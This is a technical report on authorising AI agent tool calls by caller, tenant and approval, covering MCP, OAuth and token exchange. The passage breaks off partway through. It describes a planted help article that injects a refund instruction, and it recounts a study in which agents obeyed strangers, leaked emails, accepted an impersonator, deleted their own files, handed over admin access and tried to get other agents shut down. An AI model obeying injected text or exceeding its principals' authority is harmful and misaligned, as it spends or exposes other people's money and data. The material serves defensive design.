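# Authorising AI agent tool calls by actor, tenant, capability and approval

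## Agents, tool calls and the gateway between them

An AI agent is a language model that can act by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. A tool is a named function outside the model, such as one that searches a help centre or issues a refund. Tool-call authorisation means deciding, before each call runs, whether this caller may perform this operation on this data. A company can give that job to a gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that allows or stops each call. The supply of tools has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that change things rather than only look them up.

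### The path of one call

Suppose Ana, a clerk at a shop called North, asks an AI support agent to refund order 4417, worth $40. The software around the model sends the model Ana's message and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model picks one and writes a structured request to call `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. This request is only text, so no money moves until another program carries it out.

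The agent's software sends the request to the gateway. If the gateway allows it, the call goes on to the tool, the tool instructs the payment system, and $40 leaves North's account. This payment is the side effect, the change in the world outside the model. The tool's result then enters the model's context (the text the model reads before it writes its next output), and the agent tells Ana that the refund has gone through. In a longer task, the model would now choose another tool, based partly on that result.

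According to *Chapter 4. Tool Gateway, Approval, and Audit Trail*, from an online guide to building agents, the most serious failures happen when the system writes, sends, changes or exports something. The chapter gives no incident counts, but the reasoning is easy to follow, because somebody has to recover a bad refund, while Ana can ignore a bad draft. The chapter therefore requires a gateway, at minimum, to accept only permitted tools, validate their arguments, stop a forbidden call before the side effect, and log both the decision and the execution. Reads need the same treatment. Surapani and colleagues count a lookup as a tool invocation, like a payment, because it can expose private data to someone with no right to it.

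### What MCP standardises

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts agent standards under the Linux Foundation. Developers now download MCP's main software development kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the 28 July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

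The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model and holds the conversation. It creates clients that run inside it, and each client talks to exactly one server. A server offers tools and may run on the user's machine or across the internet. Servers do not see the whole conversation and cannot see into one another.

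Two messages matter most here. With `tools/list` a client asks a server which tools it offers; with `tools/call` it asks the server to run one. Ana's refund, in the format of the July 2026 revision and without a block of metadata about the client, would look roughly like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

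{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 40}}}
```

The body holds a tool name and arguments. It has no standard field for the person who asked, the shop, or a manager's approval, so the gateway has to get any information about Ana from the token in the second line or from the company's own records.

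The July revision of the Model Context Protocol made each request self-contained. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the maintainers removed the opening handshake and the protocol-level session, so a gateway can no longer identify the caller once, at the start of a connection, and rely on the protocol to remember it. The revision also added the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers, which let a gateway read the operation without parsing the body. Those two headers can show that a call requests a refund, but not whether it is for $40 or $4,000. A server can arrange for clients to copy chosen arguments into further headers. Otherwise the gateway has to parse the body, and in either case it needs to check that the headers and body agree.

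The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools in MCP as "model-controlled", meaning that the model may find and call them on its own initiative. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. It does require servers to validate inputs and "implement proper access controls", but leaves the company to decide what is proper for a refund at North.

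### Who is calling, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that caller may perform the requested action. Surapani and colleagues separate the two because they fail differently. A system can identify an agent correctly and still let it do something nobody delegated to it.

MCP handles both with OAuth, an older web standard that lets a person give one application access to part of their account at another service without handing over a password. The first version of MCP, in November 2024, had no authorisation rules. According to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), MCP added OAuth in March 2025 and protection against using one server's token at another that June. The latest revision it lists is dated 28 July 2026. That revision is large, but it refines only six points of the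 core OAuth machinery, which was already in place (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*).

OAuth uses tokens. A token is a credential, verified by signature or lookup, that identifies its holder or specifies what the holder may do. An authorisation server issues tokens, and the MCP server, which owns the tools, checks them. When Ana's agent first connects to the refund server, the steps in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) are as follows.

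1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with HTTP status 401 and points the client to a document that names the authorisation server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server, preferably by giving a web address that leads to a description of the client.
3. The client opens a browser window, naming the one MCP server for which it wants a token. Ana logs in and approves the access.
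4. The authorisation server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The client checks, where the response names an issuer, that the code comes from the server it expected. It then exchanges the code for a token, using a secret that only the client which began the exchange can know.
5. The client repeats its first request with the token attached, and attaches the token to every later request. Each time, the MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server and no other.

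A company need not put every employee through this process for every server. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced in June that an extension for managing access centrally was stable. Administrators use it to grant access, and staff log in once to reach all their connected servers.

The MCP server must not pass Ana's token on. If the refund tool calls a payment system, it needs a separate token for that call. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states this rule without exceptions. The rule keeps a stolen or misdirected token from giving access to one service after another. Unless the second token also names Ana, the payment system can identify only the refund server, so any check that depends on Ana has to happen before the payment call.

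Tokens carry scopes, which are short labels for kinds of access, such as `files:read`. If Ana's token lacks the scope for refunds, the MCP server should answer with status 403 and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask the authorisation server for a token that includes it. The specification lets a server work out the required scope from the arguments of the call, so a company could have one scope for small refunds at North and another for large ones. But a scope records a permission that someone gave in advance. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, notes that OAuth captures the user's consent once, when access is granted, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. A scope for large refunds at North would not show the gateway whether the manager has agreed to a particular refund.

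Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is less suited to callers with no user present. OAuth lets a program obtain a token on its own behalf, and MCP allows such clients, but the August 2026 MCP roadmap describes the protocol's authorisation as "built around a person approving access in a browser". The roadmap lists a standard way to recognise agents that run as independent workloads as future work.

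The current revision of MCP gives remote servers a standard way to verify a token, although support for it is optional and local servers take their credentials from the machine they run on. Dhamsania's claim that MCP "never standardized how you prove who's calling or what they're allowed to touch" is therefore too harsh about identifying callers, but it seems right about what they may touch. A company can use scopes to set coarse permissions, but it still has to write and apply its own rules about shops, amounts and managers.

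### Deciding and enforcing

The decision point is the component that applies the policy and returns an answer. The enforcement point holds the call and acts on that answer, stopping the call if necessary. One program can do both jobs, but many designs split them so that a company can change a rule in one place without rewriting every tool.

*MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, published by Permit.io, describes the usual order of events. The gateway checks the headers and the token, adds context, queries the decision point, and forwards the call only if the decision permits it. The decision can be to allow, deny, or allow on a condition. Permit.io sells a decision point, which is a reason for some scepticism about its advice to buy one separately, but the division of work between gateway and decision point is much older than AI agents and does not depend on the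 product.

For Ana's $40 call, the decision point returns "allow" and the gateway forwards the call. For $140, it returns "allow" only on condition that a manager approves, so the gateway must hold the call until the company's records show that approval. If the gateway forwarded the call anyway, the decision would be logged but not enforced, and the money would be gone. An enforcement point can also sit elsewhere, such as in the host or the tool server, provided no call can bypass it.

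### Prompt injection

So far the request has come from Ana, but it can also come from someone else. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, in order to make the model act for someone other than its user. Suppose Ana asks the agent about the returns policy for lamps, and the agent opens a help article into which someone has inserted an instruction to refund order 4420 in full. The article enters the model's context alongside Ana's question, and the model does not reliably distinguish her instructions from text it should treat only as information. It may write a call to `issue_refund` that Ana never asked for, and the client will attach her token to it as it does to any other call.

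Surapani and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorisation, in which untrusted content leads an agent to use the user's authority. It is a form of the confused deputy problem, where a program is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. They regard a tool as both a resource to protect and a source of untrusted text. An email inbox, for example, holds private messages, but any stranger can write to it. They therefore want a system to track both who passed authority to whom and where the content behind a proposed call came from.

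If an agent trusts one server's output, Dhamsania explains, instructions hidden in that output can shape its calls to other servers that no attacker has touched. Dhamsania reports a test by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which attacks on an agent with five connected MCP servers succeeded 78.3% of the time. The rate would surely differ with another model or other attacks, but it is high enough that a company should not rely on the model to refuse. A gateway avoids that reliance by applying its rules outside the model.

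### One agent, two shops

Ana's employer runs a single support agent for two shops, North and South. The shops are its tenants, meaning customer organisations whose data a shared system must keep apart. Ana is a clerk at North, Carla is a clerk at South, and each shop has a manager. A nightly job registered to North also runs automatically, without a person requesting it.

The company offers the agent two tools, `read_article` and `issue_refund`. A third, `delete_account`, is not on the agent's list. MCP allows a server to vary its tool list according to the caller's authorisation. Leaving a tool off the list makes a call to it less likely, but a model that has been exposed to the name can still request it, so the company also needs a rule for `delete_account`.

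| Caller | `read_article` | `issue_refund` | `delete_account` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, clerk at North | North's articles | North's orders; above $100 only with approval from North's manager | Never |
| Carla, clerk at South | South's articles | South's orders; above $100 only with approval from South's manager | Never |
| Nightly job, registered to North | North's articles | Never | Never |

No agent is allowed to delete accounts, regardless of who is using it or whether a manager approves. A refund of exactly $100 needs no approval.

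## Why a valid tool name and valid arguments are not enough

A simple gateway can check that the agent may use the named tool and that the arguments fit the tool's schema, for instance that an amount is positive. According to *Chapter 4. Tool Gateway, Approval, and Audit Trail*, these checks are not enough because the gateway must also identify the caller. The chapter gives little argument for this, but a short argument supports it.

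### The same call from Ana and from Carla

Suppose Ana asks the agent to refund $40 on order 4417, which belongs to North. Or suppose Carla, at South, means to refund order 4471 but types 4417 by mistake. The model writes the same request in both cases (`issue_refund`, order 4417, $40), but only Ana's should go ahead.

1. A validator receives a tool's name and arguments, and nothing about the caller.
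2. It therefore gives the same answer to any two calls with the same name and arguments.
3. Some calls with the same name and arguments should go ahead from one caller and stop from another.
4. So the validator gets at least one of those calls wrong.

| The validator's answer | If Ana is calling | If Carla is calling |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Correct | South's clerk spends North's money |
| Refuse | Ana cannot do her job | Correct |

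Better validation of the order does not help. The gateway could confirm that order 4417 exists, that the customer paid at least $40 and that nobody has refunded it yet, but these facts are the same whoever makes the call. A validator with a clock or a counter might answer the same call differently at noon and at one o'clock, but it would distinguish Ana from Carla only by chance.

The third premise is not true of every tool. No agent may call `delete_account` for anyone, so checking the name is enough for that tool. If every clerk could refund every shop's orders, checking the arguments might be enough for refunds. The argument applies where callers have different rights over the same operation, as they do at any company that keeps each customer's data separate.

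*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public source code of two popular sets of libraries for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer limit which tools the agent can use, but by default none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The account number was well formed, so it passed schema validation. The audit covered only public code, and Stripe may apply further checks on its own servers.

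Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account was not on a list that the operator had approved. This is a useful check on arguments, but the published algorithm uses a call's context only to find a key that guards against running the same action twice. With a single policy for both shops, ScopeGate would treat Ana and Carla alike. The company would have to load a separate policy for each shop, and it would need to know who was calling to pick the right one.

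### The confused deputy

The same fault occurred decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held Tymshare's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging text replaced the billing records.

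Hardy considers having the compiler inspect file names, but finds a problem with each version. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and someone with legitimate access to the compiler's directory might want output there as well. The billing file was also not the only sensitive one, so the staff might have had to change the compiler whenever they added a file. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

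Tymshare's repair was a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats". It could now ask to open a file on the user's authority alone, and a request for the billing file would fail. Hardy was not satisfied with this, because some programs soon needed more than two hats. He preferred a design in which the user hands the compiler a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Hardy calls such a reference a capability. (The word has a looser modern sense, a named operation that policy can permit, such as issuing a refund.)

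Ana's agent is in the compiler's position because it serves both shops and can access both shops' orders. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack using a set *R* of permitted (subject, resource) pairs. The attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user, and (agent, resource) is in *R* but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent has access to the personnel database but the employee does not. For Carla's request, (agent, order 4417) is in *R* but (Carla, order 4417) is not. A gateway without the user's identity cannot look up the second pair.

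Prompt injection produces the same fault less obviously. In the case of the planted help article, whoever wrote the hidden instruction lacks authority. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. But a model's output does not reliably show whether Ana's message or the article led to the call. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

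The news site The Record reports on that advice and adds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. This seems right if the model itself has to choose whose authority to act under. Software outside the model can still make that choice by attaching the session user's verified identity to each call and checking the call against that user's rights. Text hidden in an article that Carla's agent reads then cannot cause a refund at North.

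The same text can still trigger a refund in Ana's session, because Ana is allowed to refund North's orders. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Knowing who the caller is does not help here, so the company has to rely on its other rules, such as the $100 limit.

### What an OAuth scope leaves out

Scopes travel with the token on every call, but a scope called `refunds:write` would not separate Ana from Carla, because both issue refunds and would have it in their tokens. *RFC 9396*, from the IETF, the internet standards body that publishes OAuth, explains that scopes suit broad requests, such as read access to a profile, but cannot express a request to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant.

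Olivier (2026), whose company Cerbos sells a policy engine, gives three reasons in *MCP authorization standards* why scopes fall short for tool calls. The token belongs to the agent and does not show which person the agent is serving. A scope names a category, such as reading tickets, while the decision concerns one ticket. And an authorisation server fixes the scopes before anyone knows the arguments of the call. The first reason is overstated, because Olivier claims that OAuth has "no standard slot" for the person behind an agent but then describes a standard, RFC 8693, that provides one. Olivier later argues more carefully that no widely adopted method carries this information reliably through a long chain of services.

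The third reason also needs qualifying, because the Model Context Protocol lets the required scope depend on the arguments. The company could define the scopes `refunds:north` and `refunds:south`. When a call for order 4417 arrived, the refund server would look up the order, find that it belonged to North and require `refunds:north`. Ana's token has that scope, but Carla's doesn't. This may be enough for two shops.

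This works only because the scope now includes the caller's shop and the server looks up who owns the order. If the agent used one token for both shops, that token would contain both scopes and Carla's call would pass. Covering 2,000 shops with 30 operations each would also take 60,000 scopes. Tokens also tend to gain scopes with use, because under the MCP specification a client that lacks a scope requests it together with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs elsewhere.

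RFC 9396 adds structured details to an OAuth request, so a client could ask for a token that covers one payment to one merchant. This is much closer to what a refund requires, but MCP's authorisation specification does not list RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on. Somebody would also still have to write the rule for which clerk may receive which token.

### What happened when strangers gave the orders

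*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known record of agents obeying the wrong person. It covers six agents that had email, chat, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong.

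Many of the harmful requests were ordinary. People who were not the owner asked two agents to list files, move data and run simple commands, and the agents did most of what they asked. Another agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, with senders and subject lines, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. An owner might reasonably have made any of these requests, and a check on the command or its arguments would have found nothing wrong.

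In another case, a researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match the owner's. The agent noticed at first because Discord gives each account an ID that stays the same when the name changes. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation, and it accepted the researcher as the owner. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files and handed over administrative access. The account ID was still available and would have shown that the researcher was not the owner, but no rule outside the model required anyone to check it.

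A third attack required no impersonation. A non-owner persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The non-owner could still edit the document and later added instructions to it. The agent followed them, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down.

The agents also withstood some attacks, including more than fourteen variations on fake system commands and invented authority tags. When two agents with the same owner and underlying model received the same request to move a file, one refused and the other complied. Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures occur and did not try to estimate how often. Their study is good evidence that the wrong caller can cause harm with an ordinary command, but it did not test whether a gateway would have prevented that harm, because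 the agents had no restrictions on tool use.

### Nine cases, three designs

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, took up that question by reconstructing the eleven cases. aiAuthZ is a gateway that ties each tool call to a verified user through a signature on every message the user sends. Kodathala classes seven cases as failures of identity or authorisation and two as runaway resource use, and excludes the other two as outside a gateway's job. One exclusion is questionable because Kodathala describes the case as an owner's destructive but permitted action, whereas in Shapira and colleagues' account of the matching case, an agent wiped its email setup at a non-owner's request.

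On the remaining nine cases, Kodathala compared the full gateway with two simpler designs.

| Design | What it relies on | Cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Argument rules alone | Limits on values such as file paths and web addresses | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens alone | Proof of who passed authority to the agent | 0 of 9 |
| aiAuthZ | A verified user, together with argument rules | 9 of 9 |

In the five cases that argument rules missed, the attacker used a tool that people generally need, such as a command line, in a way that looked harmless. A rule that ignores who is calling can't block the impostor without also blocking everyone else, including the owner. The company has the same problem with order 4417.

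The two simpler designs imitate published systems, the Open Agent Passport and the Agent Identity Protocol. Kodathala rewrote their policy logic and did not run their code, so the scores show what happens when a gateway lacks a component. They are little guide to how either product would perform, since a real installation might include checks that the rewritten version leaves out. The zero is especially easy to misread because, as Kodathala points out, the Agent Identity Protocol is designed to work alongside a policy engine. The comparison also has no version with verified users but no argument rules, so it does not show how many of the nine cases identity checks alone would stop.

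I would not read much into the exact proportion either.

Most of the attacks in Shapira and colleagues' study came from people who were not the owner, so the cases were bound to include many wrong callers. Kodathala also built the winning system and wrote the policies for all three designs. The result therefore illustrates the argument about Ana and Carla more than testing it, but it does show that the problem arises outside invented examples.

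### Four objections

Adding the caller's name to the arguments, as in `issue_refund`, order 4417, $40, requested by Ana, does not establish who made the request, because the model writes the arguments. Carla could tell the agent that she is Ana, or a hidden instruction could supply the name, much as a display name was enough to fool the agent on Discord. Mellafe Zuvic's objection to default tool handling applies here too, because the model would provide both the action and the fact that authorises it. The name can stay in the arguments if trusted software fills it in from a verified token after the model has finished, overwriting anything the model put there.

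Giving each actor its own allowlist is a sound way to write policy, and it would keep the nightly job away from refunds. But this is already a check on the caller, because the gateway has to know who is calling before it can choose a list. Tool names alone also can't separate the two clerks, since `issue_refund` belongs on both their lists. Ana's entry has to specify North's orders and Carla's has to specify South's. Running a separate agent for each shop, with credentials that reach only that shop's data, would achieve much the same separation, and with only two shops it may well be simpler.

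A company should keep the permission check in the downstream service. The service that stores the orders has a record of which shop owns order 4417, and its check still applies if someone bypasses the gateway. But the service can only base its check on the information it receives. At Tymshare, the downstream service was the operating system, and it checked the compiler's permissions rather than the user's because nothing in the request distinguished between them.

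MCP servers often create the same situation. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that the systems behind an MCP server typically see the server's identity, not the caller's. They analysed the code of 6,137 servers and judged 2,846 (46.4%) insecure because they checked no authorisation, reused an earlier approval for later callers, or applied their checks inconsistently. The paper's tables list only 2,554 servers as secure and leave about 700 in neither group, so the true insecure share could be higher. Most of the servers were small projects with at most 50 GitHub stars, but the most popular ones did no better. A downstream check can distinguish Ana from Carla only if each service along the way passes on a verified record of who made the request.

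An agent with a single user can still have several callers. Rules about tools and arguments can be enough when there is only one caller, because no two callers can then have different rights, but this is true less often than it appears. Every agent in *Agents of Chaos* had one owner, yet strangers still gave it orders by email and chat. Other software can also be a caller. Huang and colleagues describe an MCP server that runs Git commands without checking who is asking, so any program that can reach the server can use it, even on a computer with one user.

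The objection holds for hidden text that takes effect in the owner's own session. Kodathala concedes that verifying the user does not by itself constrain this attack. It may be the most likely attack on a personal assistant that reads its owner's email, and limits on amounts and recipients will do more to prevent it than another check on who is calling.

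## The actor: which person and which agent are calling

The actor is whoever is making a call. When Ana asks for the refund on order 4417, she makes the request and the agent's software sends it, and the company may well trust them with different things. The gateway needs to record both, because it cannot apply the agent's limits if it records only Ana, and it runs into the confused deputy problem again if it records only the agent.

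### Four kinds of caller

Ana can call a tool herself, through a program on her computer that only carries out her command. She can also ask the agent to act on her behalf, in which case it uses her authority but remains identifiable as a separate actor. An agent can also act as itself, using rights the company has granted it and no user's authority. A service, such as the nightly job, can call tools without a person making the request. Microsoft gives automation and backup as typical cases of access with no user signed in.

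A service such as a nightly job makes the calls its programmers wrote. An agent acting as itself chooses its own calls, so it can change course while running unattended because of something it has read. This is a reason to give it narrower rights than a service doing the same work.

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, records some of these differences in the tokens it issues to agents. Each token below identifies the agent as the party using it, but the tokens differ in their subject, which is the identity whose rights they carry.

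| Situation | Subject type (`idtyp`) | Whose ID the token carries (`oid`) | Mark on the subject (`xms_sub_fct`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acting for a person | `user` | The person's | No agent mark |
| Agent acting as itself | `app` | The agent's | 11 |
| Agent using a user account of its own | `user` | The agent's user account | 13 |

The last row is needed because some systems accept only users. A gateway that treats `user` as proof of a human would mistake that token for one like Ana's, so it must also check the value in the last column. Microsoft also advises against authorising agents by their parent application, because several agents can share one parent and would all gain access.

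An agent may call some tools as the employee and others as itself during a single task. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, a post on a consultancy's blog, describes a design with four tool servers. The agent searches company documents as the employee, so it finds only what the employee could read. It queries a database as itself, because the task needs a fixed set of tables and it would take extra machinery to match rows to employees. The agent has no token for email, so it proposes a message and a separate program sends it under the authority of the employee who approved it. The fourth server belongs to an outside vendor, and only the employee can grant access to their account there. A company that used the same authority for every tool would get at least one of these cases wrong.

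### "The agent for Ana"

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a logic in which a person and a program together form one caller. It calls any source of requests a principal. A simple principal can be a person, a machine or a communication channel, and a compound principal combines several. The relevant compound here is "B for A", meaning B acting on behalf of A, as in "the support agent for Ana".

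The logic rests on a relation called "speaks for". A speaks for B if, whenever A makes a statement, others may believe that B makes it too. For example, a terminal speaks for the user sitting at it. If the agent spoke for Ana in this sense, every request it wrote would count as hers, even one that came from a planted help article. Quoting is weaker because the agent only claims that Ana said something, and the claim may be false.

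Delegation takes two statements. Let A be Ana and B the agent, and write `B|A` for "B quoting A" and `⇒` for "speaks for":

```
A   says (B|A ⇒ B for A)     Ana delegates
B|A says (B|A ⇒ B for A)     the agent accepts
therefore B|A ⇒ B for A
```

From then on, the agent can make a request as "the agent for Ana" by quoting her. The second statement matters because the agent adds its own authority to Ana's when it accepts, and Lampson and colleagues say a program "should not do this accidentally". Hardy's compiler accidentally added its own authority to its user's in the case of the billing file.

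An access list in this system has to name the person and the agent as a pair. An entry for Ana alone does not cover the agent acting for Ana, and neither does an entry for the agent alone. The paper's example is a file that a particular user may read through an accounting program. The list need not let that user open the file in any other way, so a pair can have a right that the person alone lacks.

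### The intersection rule

Listing every pair of person and agent would be tedious at a company with thousands of staff. GitHub, the code-hosting service, applies a simpler rule to apps that act for a user: the app can reach only what both the user and the app may reach. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes effective permission in the same way, as an intersection. In symbols, with *R* for the set of permitted operations,

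*R*(agent for Ana) = *R*(agent) ∩ *R*(Ana).

Suppose the company has given Ana some rights that it never gave the agent, while the agent can work at both shops:

| Operation | Ana | Agent | Agent for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read North's articles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund North's orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit North's articles | Yes | No | No |
| Change North's prices | Yes | No | No |
| See North's staff rota | Yes | No | No |
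| Read South's articles | No | Yes | No |
| Refund South's orders | No | Yes | No |

Ana has five rights and the agent has four, but only the two they share apply when the agent acts for her. A gateway that checked only the agent's rights would let Ana use the agent to refund South's orders, which she has no right to do herself. If it checked only Ana's rights, text hidden in an article could make the agent change North's prices, which the company never meant an agent to do.

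The rule applies to levels of access as well as to lists. In GitHub's example, an app has write access to a repository but the user has only read access, so a token for the app acting as that user can only read.

Lampson and colleagues' lists could let Ana issue refunds only through the agent, but intersection alone cannot. The company might want this restriction so that refunds go through the gateway, which applies its limits, and Ana never issues them by hand in the payment system. If *R*(Ana) means what she can do by hand, it contains no refunds, so the agent for Ana cannot issue them either. The company can instead record that Ana may refund North's orders and set a separate rule that the payment system accepts refunds only from the gateway. *R*(Ana) then describes what she may bring about, whichever program she uses.

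Nor does the rule stop the planted refund of order 4420, since both sets contain refunds at North.

### Impersonation and delegation in OAuth

To apply the intersection rule, a gateway must get both identities from data the model cannot write. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way for a program to trade one token for another, and a format that can carry both identities.

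The exchange can result in impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies only Ana, so a service that receives it can't tell the agent from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both Ana and the agent. A delegation exchange for the refund would go like this:

1. The agent's software sends the authorisation server a `subject_token`, which represents Ana, and an `actor_token`, which represents the agent. It can also specify the service where it wants to use the new token and the scope it needs.
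2. The authorisation server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ana. Ana's token can carry a claim called `may_act`, which identifies a party allowed to do so.
3. The server issues a new token, and the agent attaches it to the call.

The contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://refunds.example.com",
  "exp": 1796470200,
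  "sub": "ana@north.example",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The `sub` claim identifies the subject, Ana. The `act` claim identifies the agent, which Jones and colleagues call the actor, using the word more narrowly than this report does. If the agent's software leaves out the `actor_token`, it can get at most impersonation, not delegation.

An impersonation token can still be safe, since the authorisation server can restrict it to one service, a few minutes or a single use. But the refund server cannot tell the agent's calls from Ana's own, so it cannot apply agent-only limits or record whether Ana or the agent acted. GitHub, for example, makes this distinction in its logs by listing the user as the actor and marking the access as coming from an app. A comment posted this way shows the user's picture with the app's badge on it.

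The authorisation server should also authenticate the program that requests a token exchange. Jones and colleagues leave this to each deployment, but warn that without authentication, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

#### Earlier actors in a chain

If the support agent passes work to another agent, a further exchange can nest one `act` claim inside another. The outermost identifies the current actor and the innermost the earliest. Suppose the support agent asks a pricing agent to change a price for Ana:

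```
"sub": "ana@north.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "pricing-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

A service that receives this token may base its decision on Ana, the token's other top-level claims and the pricing agent, but it must not base it on the support agent. Jones and colleagues call prior actors such as the support agent "informational only", so a service can log them but not use them to allow or refuse a call.

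The restriction makes it awkward to apply the intersection rule to a whole chain, but there is a case for it. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving or validating the path from one exchange to the next. A service that refused calls because of an earlier actor would therefore accept the same call if an exchange had dropped that actor's name. Their draft standard offers six formats for recording the chain, some of them verifiable. McGuinness (2026) finds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that the standards also lack a consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token, or to mark whether that actor is an agent or some other program. Both documents are drafts, so a company that relies on long chains today has to set its own rules.

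### Signing each message

A token that identifies Ana and the agent does not establish that Ana has just asked for anything. The agent may have held it for an hour. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, ties each call to a recent message instead. Every user receives a secret key at enrolment, and the user's client program signs each message with it. The signature is an HMAC, a code that only someone with the key can compute, and it covers five fields:

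- the user's identifier;
- the session's identifier;
- a hash of the message, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does;
- a random number for one use only, known as a nonce;
- the time.

For "refund order 4417, $40", the gateway then works through these steps.

1. It checks that the time on the message is within 300 seconds of its own clock.
2. It recomputes the signature with its copy of Ana's key and compares the two. If somebody has changed the order number, the hash differs and the check fails.
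3. It checks that it has not seen the nonce before and stores it. Anyone who copies the message and sends it again, even ten seconds later, gets a refusal.
4. If this is the session's first verified message, the gateway binds the session to Ana. It will reject a message from Carla in the same session.
5. It makes this the session's active message, for a limited time.
6. When the model writes the refund call, the agent's software must send the active message's identifier along with it. The gateway looks up the user behind that message and applies the policy for that user's role.

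The agent's software also has a credential, but that credential identifies only the software. The gateway never relies on the software to identify the user. In a test on a separate virtual machine, a user who was not the owner signed a message, and the agent then tried to run a shell command. The gateway refused the command because the user's role was "member".

The signature shows that Ana's key signed a message in this session. The gateway never compares that message with the call, so the call may not match the request in the message.

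The design also has a weakness if one installation of the agent's software serves many people. An attacker who controlled that software could send a call for Carla's purposes under Ana's session while Ana's message was still active. This follows from the design, though Kodathala did not test it. The attacker could still impersonate only people who had written recently, which is much better than being able to impersonate anyone.

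This choice of key has two drawbacks. The gateway has a copy of every user's key and could forge a signature, so its records prove authenticity to the company that runs it but not to an outsider who distrusts that company. Each client also needs signing software, because an ordinary chat application will not sign by itself. The published policy covers users' roles and the arguments of calls. It gives different users different rights but does not give each agent its own, so it applies only the user half of the intersection rule.

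### Attestation tokens at Snap

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, checks both the person and the agent behind a call. Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes how its engineers came to do this. In an early test, a call that worked on an engineer's own machine was rejected as forbidden when it went through a central gateway, because it reached the receiving service under the tool server's account instead of the engineer's. In another, an agent submitted a code change for an engineer, and the change appeared to come from the agent's GitHub app. Snap's internal services had always identified only their immediate caller, so if A called B and B called C, C could not identify A.

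Snap's developers and security team built a credential called an Agent Attestation Token, which identifies the original requester and the agent making the call. For example, if an engineer on Slack asks Casper, Snap's agent for employees, to update a ticket, and Casper makes the call, the token identifies both the engineer and Casper.

1. Snap's software verifies Slack's signature on the message and looks up who sent it.
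2. Casper obtains a token that identifies the engineer as requester and Casper as caller. Only a few trusted services can obtain a token with somebody else as the requester.
3. Casper sends the tool call and the token to the gateway.
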